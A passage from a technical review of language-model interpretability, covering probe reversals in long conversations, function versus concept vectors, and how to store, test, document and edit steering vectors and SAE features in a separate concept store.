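Several of Lampinen and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, even though one story was about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies reversed much of the change in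 the readings.

Conversation scripts from other sources caused reversals similar to those caused by a conversation Gemma had taken part in. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version. The small model may follow long conversations less well, so this is only weak evidence that the problem grows with size.

Training the probe with opposite-day examples did little to prevent reversals in the longer conversations. A probe trained on many roles and topics might do better. The researchers looked at only a few conversations because each needed its own set of questions.

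The effect of steering can also reverse. For this test, the researchers used a different direction, taken just before the answer, that was meant to make the model more likely to say "Yes". With no conversation, it worked as intended on questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made the model more likely to say "No". On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the conversation. A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

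The researchers measured the "factual" direction after the answer was already in the text, so this experiment does not show that the direction itself influences the answers. They acknowledge that its causal role is unknown.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

The format of a prompt is also part of its context. A model can learn to give opposites from pairs such as "hot → cold", from similar pairs with French answers, or from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the model represents "opposite" the same way each time. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on seven relations in three formats.

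They built two kinds of vector, both from the outputs of attention heads at the last token. The difference is in how they chose the heads:

- For a function vector, they patched each head's output into a prompt with scrambled examples and kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer.
- For a concept vector, they kept the heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. This is a narrower meaning of "concept vector" than the one a concept store uses.

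The two methods' top 20 heads had between zero and four in common, depending on the model. So the heads that best represented a relation across formats were mostly different from the ones that caused the right answer.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The model could still represent "opposite" the same way in both formats. Suppose the two formats contribute (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and "opposite" contributes (0, 0, 1) to both. The resulting vectors, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), have a cosine of only 0.1, although their last entries are identical. Subtracting each format's average over all seven relations would check for a common part, as subtracting the average over seven days did for the weekdays.

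The format part still matters when someone adds the whole vector. In a steering test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with three examples of opposites, two examples of English-to-French translation, and then the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. These were the largest increases after adding a vector for "opposite":

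| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model begin a multiple-choice answer. Across the other tests, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors gave more consistent results when they didn't. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts also raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. These vectors seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language, along with the relation.

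The concept vector might therefore be the better choice for "opposite" when the prompt already contains that relation, since it could strengthen the relation in the "salty" test. But it had almost no effect when the prompt gave no examples, and starting the task in that case required the function vector.

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiments do not settle which is right. The heads behind concept vectors may detect the relation while those behind function vectors carry it out. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may be a backup that normally contributes little. Either way, a vector needs to be tested both for steering and in a format other than the one it came from, because passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

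## Deciding what to store for each concept

Once the tests have shown how a model represents a concept, the next step is to decide what to store in the concept's row. Existing collections offer some precedents, but most store a single direction per concept at each layer.

### Collections that already exist

The smallest collections are libraries of ready-made steering vectors. *EasyEdit2* includes vectors for sentiment, safety and particular tasks, and configuration files that record how to generate and apply vectors with each method. The package page for Saklas, *Activation steering and trait monitoring for HuggingFace transformers*, lists 26 built-in concepts. Each has one vector per layer, made from 45 pairs of contrasting texts.

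In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection of 40,000 English words. GPT-4 wrote about 30 sentences for each word, and the researchers extracted one direction per word from the activations at each layer. For a given task, such as making replies less toxic, GPT-4 labels each word as benign or undesirable.

In their method, the effect of a row can depend on which other rows are stored. During a run, the method approximates each activation as a sparse sum of the stored directions, removes the terms for undesirable words and keeps everything else. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so a happy cat is at (1.6, 0.8). If both rows are stored, the sum contains one unit of each, and removing "cat" leaves "happy" intact. If only the "cat" row is stored, the closest match is 1.6 units of "cat", and removing them leaves (0, 0.8), which is missing the 0.6 in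 the first coordinate of "happy".

Public SAE dictionaries are larger still. The 256 dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B contain about 21 million vectors. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the dictionaries hold about 86 billion numbers, over ten times as many as the model has parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Steering tools can use such dictionaries directly. *EasySteer* (2025), for example, retrieves SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them.

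Some methods for correcting a model's mistakes also store vectors outside the weights. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that a wrongly answered question produced at one layer, and the value is a vector trained to produce the right answer. If a new activation falls within the radius around a key, that entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs as usual. Questions with nearby keys and the same answer can share an entry, so 137 entries were enough for 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model.

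*Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury et al., 2024) instead writes facts into a single matrix of 512 × 768 numbers. Each fact can affect many rows of the matrix, so no row is reserved for one fact.

The closest proposal to a separately governed concept store seems to be *MemOS* (2025), a design for managing everything a language model remembers. It mentions steering vectors as worth storing, and keeps a record of each item's origin, date, permissions, lifespan and version history. But it doesn't explain how to check that a stored vector matches the model's own encoding of a concept. Related work mostly covers other kinds of content. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews external stores for facts, past experience and unfinished work. *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)* (2026) proposes rules about which concepts and relations a system may recall from an explicit memory.

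| Collection | What one entry holds | What it records besides |
|---|---|---|
| *EasyEdit2* | A steering vector | Method and settings, in separate files |
| Luo and colleagues | A word and one direction per layer | Example sentences, and a label for each task |
| He and colleagues | An atom and its encoder weights | Layer, site and dictionary size |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | A key, a value and a radius | The correct answer |
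| Das and colleagues | No separate entries | Nothing for individual facts |
| *MemOS* | Text, activations or changes to weights | Origin, date, permissions, lifespan, versions |

### One vector for the concept or one for each value

Nobody seems to have argued directly that a table with one vector per concept misrepresents a model. Bhalla and colleagues come close by proposing that interpretability should treat geometric objects, not only directions, as its basic units. The claim about tables is an inference from the evidence on days, dates, numbers and places, and whether it holds depends on what each row stands for.

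"Day of the week" is a concept with seven values. A single row holding the average of all the activations for days can help detect that a text names a day, but not which day. Storing a centroid for each day in its own row preserves the differences between every pair of days. These centroids are enough to recover the ring that the days form, including its order and its bends into further dimensions. A table of single vectors can therefore represent a circle without distortion, as long as it has a row for each value and the rows are comparable.

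To be comparable, the seven vectors need the same origin, scale, layer and set of contexts. Subtracting the same centre from every day changes nothing about their layout. Nor does subtracting the average of the other six days from each one, because

Monday − (average of the other six) = 7/6 × (Monday − average of all seven)

and the same holds for the other days, so the ring only grows by a sixth. But people often make each vector separately, with its own set of contrasting texts. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and its contrasting texts average (0, 0), while Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and its contrasting texts average (−1.5, 0.4). The stored vectors are then (1, 0) and (0.60, 0.03). They are only 0.40 apart, less than half the distance between neighbouring days on the original circle, although each vector may work well for detecting its own day.

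Rescaling can do as much damage. If the centroids for three ages lie at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), scaling each to unit length turns all three into (0.71, 0.71). He et al. rescale their SAE atoms this way so that each vector gives only a direction. This loses nothing in an SAE, because the encoder supplies the strength separately, but a table of centroids has no encoder, so the three ages become indistinguishable.

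Different contexts can also distort the layout. Context shifts all the days together, so if Monday's centroid comes from news reports and Thursday's from opening hours, the difference between them includes the difference between the two kinds of text. The safest practice is to use the same sentences for all seven days, save the raw centroids, and store the centre as a separate vector. Users can then centre or rescale all the centroids in the same way, but they can't recover the origin if it wasn't saved.

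### Choosing a format

These are the main options for Llama-3.1-8B at one layer:

| What to store | Numbers | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 4,096 | The concept varies only by degree, or the row stands for one value |
| A read vector and a write vector | 8,192 | The row has both uses, and one vector does badly at one of them |
| Seven centroids | 28,672 | The values are known and separate |
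| A plane with a centre and seven pairs of coordinates | 12,302 | Two dimensions do as well as the full centroids |
| A curve through seven centroids | 28,672, plus a rule for joining them | Points between the values also have a meaning |
| Ten SAE atoms with their encoder weights | About 82,000 | Nobody knows the values in advance |
| A matrix that computes the vector from the context | 16.8 million | The right vector changes with context in a predictable way |

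The plane needs one vector for the centre and two for its directions, which makes 12,288 numbers, plus 14 coordinates. To rebuild Tuesday, one adds 0.62 times the first direction and 0.78 times the second to the centre. In general, n values in d dimensions take

(d + 1) × 4,096 + n × d

numbers. Seven centroids can differ in up to six dimensions, and keeping all six would take 28,714 numbers, slightly more than storing the centroids themselves. The saving comes from discarding dimensions, so it requires a test that the model doesn't need them. Concepts with many values gain much more. If Llama-3.1-8B had a curve like the character count, with 150 values in six dimensions, a subspace would take 29,572 numbers and separate centroids would take 614,400.

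A fitted curve adds almost nothing to the size of the table. Every point on a cubic spline through seven centroids is a weighted sum of those centroids, so the curve can be rebuilt from the centroids, their order and the spline rule. Repeating the steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also requires the 64 principal components that the intervention replaced, which add 262,144 numbers. The objection to storing a curve is that it implies that the points between known values are also meaningful. For weekdays, the evidence favours seven discrete points, at least where the text names the day.

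If an SAE dictionary keeps only the strongest few atoms, an atom can drop out because others are stronger, so a store that copies ten atoms can't reproduce their behaviour without the full dictionary. He and colleagues convert their dictionaries after training so that each atom fires whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold. A store can then copy a group of atoms, with their encoder weights and the threshold, without the rest of the dictionary. This copy is safer than a list of atom numbers, because a retrained dictionary may divide the same concept into different atoms.

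Storing a function makes sense when no fixed vector works across contexts. The function can be a matrix, but it can also be a lookup like the one Hartvigsen and colleagues use, whose output depends on where the current activation falls. One lookup entry would take only 8,193 numbers at this model's width. Another option, which takes no storage, is to run a text once with each of the seven days and subtract the average. However, a function is harder to inspect than a vector, and a flexible one can learn to produce the right output without matching the model's own encoding.

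When a vector fails because it combines several concepts, splitting it into separate rows is better than storing a subspace. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to split it that pairs activations from positive and negative texts with their nearest neighbours, trains an SAE on the differences, and steers with each resulting direction to see what it does. If one direction makes the text formal and another makes it long, they belong in separate rows.

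Saving space is rarely a good reason to choose a simpler format. Seven centroids at all 32 layers come to 917,504 numbers, or about 1.8 megabytes at two bytes each. Almost 9,000 concepts of this size would contain as many numbers as the model, which has roughly 8 billion. Dictionaries that link layers are an exception, because their size grows with the square of the number of layers (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). For most rows, collecting the texts and testing the result takes more work than storing the entry, so it makes sense to store only the layers where the entry works.

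### Putting the entry back into the model

An entry that someone will use to change the model should pass a test in which the model runs with the stored item in place of the real one. For a set of seven centroids, the test could go as follows:

1. Before computing the centroids, set aside some texts that name a day, including kinds of text that will not go into the centroids.
2. Take one of these texts that names Monday, make a copy that names Thursday, and record the model's next-word probabilities for both.
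3. Run the Monday text again. At the word "Monday", subtract the stored Monday centroid from the activation and add the stored Thursday centroid.
4. Measure how close the new probabilities are to those for the Thursday text.

The result can take the form of a share:

share recovered = 1 − H(changed run, Thursday run) / H(Monday run, Thursday run)

H is the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of two lists of probabilities, divided by √2. Suppose only two next words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the Monday text, 0.1 and 0.9 after the Thursday text, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the changed run. The distance to the Thursday text is then 0.10 from the changed run and 0.63 from the Monday text, so the entry recovers 84% of the difference.

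The 84% is best judged against the score from copying the entire activation from the Thursday run at that layer, which may also fall short of 100% if some of the information has already moved to another token. Swapping the labels of the stored days should lower the score sharply. It also helps to run the same test with a simpler format. If the plane recovers 83% and the centroids recover 84%, the plane is probably enough. The result should include both the average and the share of texts on which the entry moved the output the wrong way.

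The day in each text should affect what comes next. If the Monday and Thursday texts lead to nearly the same probabilities, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a tiny change can look like a large success or failure.

The test also has to cover side effects. Hartvigsen and colleagues check whether a new correction works, whether earlier corrections still work, and whether the model still performs as well on its original test data. Das and colleagues also test paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Their larger model succeeded on 99.6% of the edited facts and 88.4% of the paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, was 80.4%, compared with 83.0% for the model they started from. For a weekday row, a paraphrase could be "the day after Sunday", and the neighbours could be months and dates.

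A change that barely affects one model's performance can noticeably reduce another's. Luo and colleagues removed undesirable concepts while two versions of Llama 2 answered ordinary exam questions. The 13-billion-parameter version's score fell from 54.9% to 54.1%, while the 7-billion version's fell from 43.4% to 37.1%. Another check is to insert the stored reconstruction into the model on unrelated text and measure how much worse it predicts the next word, as He and colleagues do for their SAEs.

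Rows used only for monitoring don't need the replacement test, but they must give accurate readings on the kind of text they will monitor, including long conversations if people will use them there.

### What an entry has to record

A list of 4,096 numbers doesn't reveal which model or layer it came from. To repeat the work, someone needs at least these details:

| Detail | Example for the days of the week |
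|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, base version, with the exact file |
| Place | Residual stream after layer 10, at the word for the day |
| Texts | 200 sentences, each run with all seven days |
| Method | Centroids, with the code and its settings |
| Centre and scale | Raw activations, with the centre stored separately |
| Use | Replace one day with another by subtracting and adding centroids |
| Tests | Share recovered, failures and side effects, with the test texts |
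| History | Who made or changed the entry, when and why, and its licence |

Small differences in how activations are prepared can matter. For example, He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens, put a start marker in front of it, and left the marker's activation out of the training data. They also scaled the activations to an average length of 64, the square root of 4,096, and later adjusted the weights to undo the scaling. If the original activations at a layer averaged 16 in length, a centroid computed before the weights were adjusted would be four times too long to use in the model.

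Changes to the model's weights can have the same effect even when its outputs stay the same. Before an MLP reads an activation, many models rescale it and multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain. *Gemma Scope* (2024) moved these gains into the MLP's weights for its transcoders. Suppose the gains are 2 and 0.5 and the rescaled activation is (1, 1). The MLP's input is then (2, 0.5) in the original model and (1, 1) in the altered one, but both produce the same output. A vector made for one version would give wrong readings in the other.

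Entries that point to a public SAE need to identify the exact dictionary as well as the atom's number, because atom 500 may represent something quite different in another dictionary for the same layer. The appendix of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a good example. It lists a file for each layer, and each file name includes the dictionary's size and the average number of active atoms. Terms of use also differ between dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used four public or shared sets of dictionaries. Three had different open licences, and one required its author's permission.

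### Why editing the store need not change the model

The effect of an edit depends on how the store is connected to the model. If auditors use the store only to read activations, editing or deleting a row changes their measurements but not the model.

Other stores affect the output because software applies their entries while the model runs. In the store that Hartvigsen and colleagues describe, deleting an entry brings back the mistake it corrected, and so does running the model without the software. Deletion can also do the opposite of what an administrator intends. In the method of Luo and colleagues, the software uses the row for "murder" to remove that concept from an activation, so deleting the row leaves the concept in place.

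Das and colleagues connect the language model more closely to its memory by training the two together, so changing the memory changes the model's answers. Erasing a single row of the matrix can't delete a fact, so their method recalculates the matrix as the best fit to all the remaining facts. But what the language model had already learned from other text stays in its weights.

Carrying an edit over to the weights is much harder. *AI Engram* (2026) explains that one weight matrix supports many concepts at once, with no obvious way to match its numbers to particular memories. A constant steering vector is an exception, because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a fixed term to a layer's output, which developers can build into the model. Replacing Monday with Thursday is harder because the edit should apply only where the text names Monday. Removing a concept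 is harder still, because the model may hold other copies of it in later layers, as it seems to for sums.

The connection can also change over time. *MemOS* proposes turning frequently used items into small sets of weights for faster access. Deleting the original item would then leave the copy in the weights, unless someone traced that copy through the version history and deleted it too. Further training can also change the model while the store stays the same. Google DeepMind provides separately finetuned dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 rather than reusing the base models' dictionaries. An organisation that updates its model should therefore repeat the acceptance tests, and if it claims to have removed a concept, it should test the model with the store disconnected.

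### When a simple store is good enough

A single vector is often adequate for a specific job. Making a model's tone more cheerful, for example, doesn't require knowing the full geometry of emotion. *EasyEdit2* used a difference-of-means vector to make Gemma-2-9B write more positively. The share of positive outputs rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 67% for an automatically written prompt, and the text stayed as fluent as before. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 56% to 66% with the vector and to 62% with the prompt.

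A large set of single vectors can also make up for some of the limits of each one. Luo and colleagues argue that it matters less if their vector for "kill" mixes violence with harmless phrases such as "killing time", because the store also contains "murder" and "spend", and the sparse sum can use whichever fits. They don't test this example directly, but they ran a related experiment with one direction per concept at each layer. They began with a small set of emotion words and a safety score of 50%. Decomposing activations over 10,000 concepts raised the score to 58%, and removing more concepts, with a better method for selecting them, eventually raised it to 77%.

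Simple entries are also easier to check. One vector has a direction and a strength, while a curve also involves a choice of dimensions, an order for the points and a rule for joining them, any of which can be wrong. So it is reasonable to start with one vector and move to a richer format only if the vector fails the acceptance test and the richer format passes.

The row's name should then state the use for which the vector was tested and passed. A single vector can justify the name "detects Monday in English news", whereas "day of the week" implies much more. A team that filters news by day could use seven such detectors, even if they were made separately. A team that moves appointments from one day to another inside the model needs seven comparable centroids, because it will use the differences between them.
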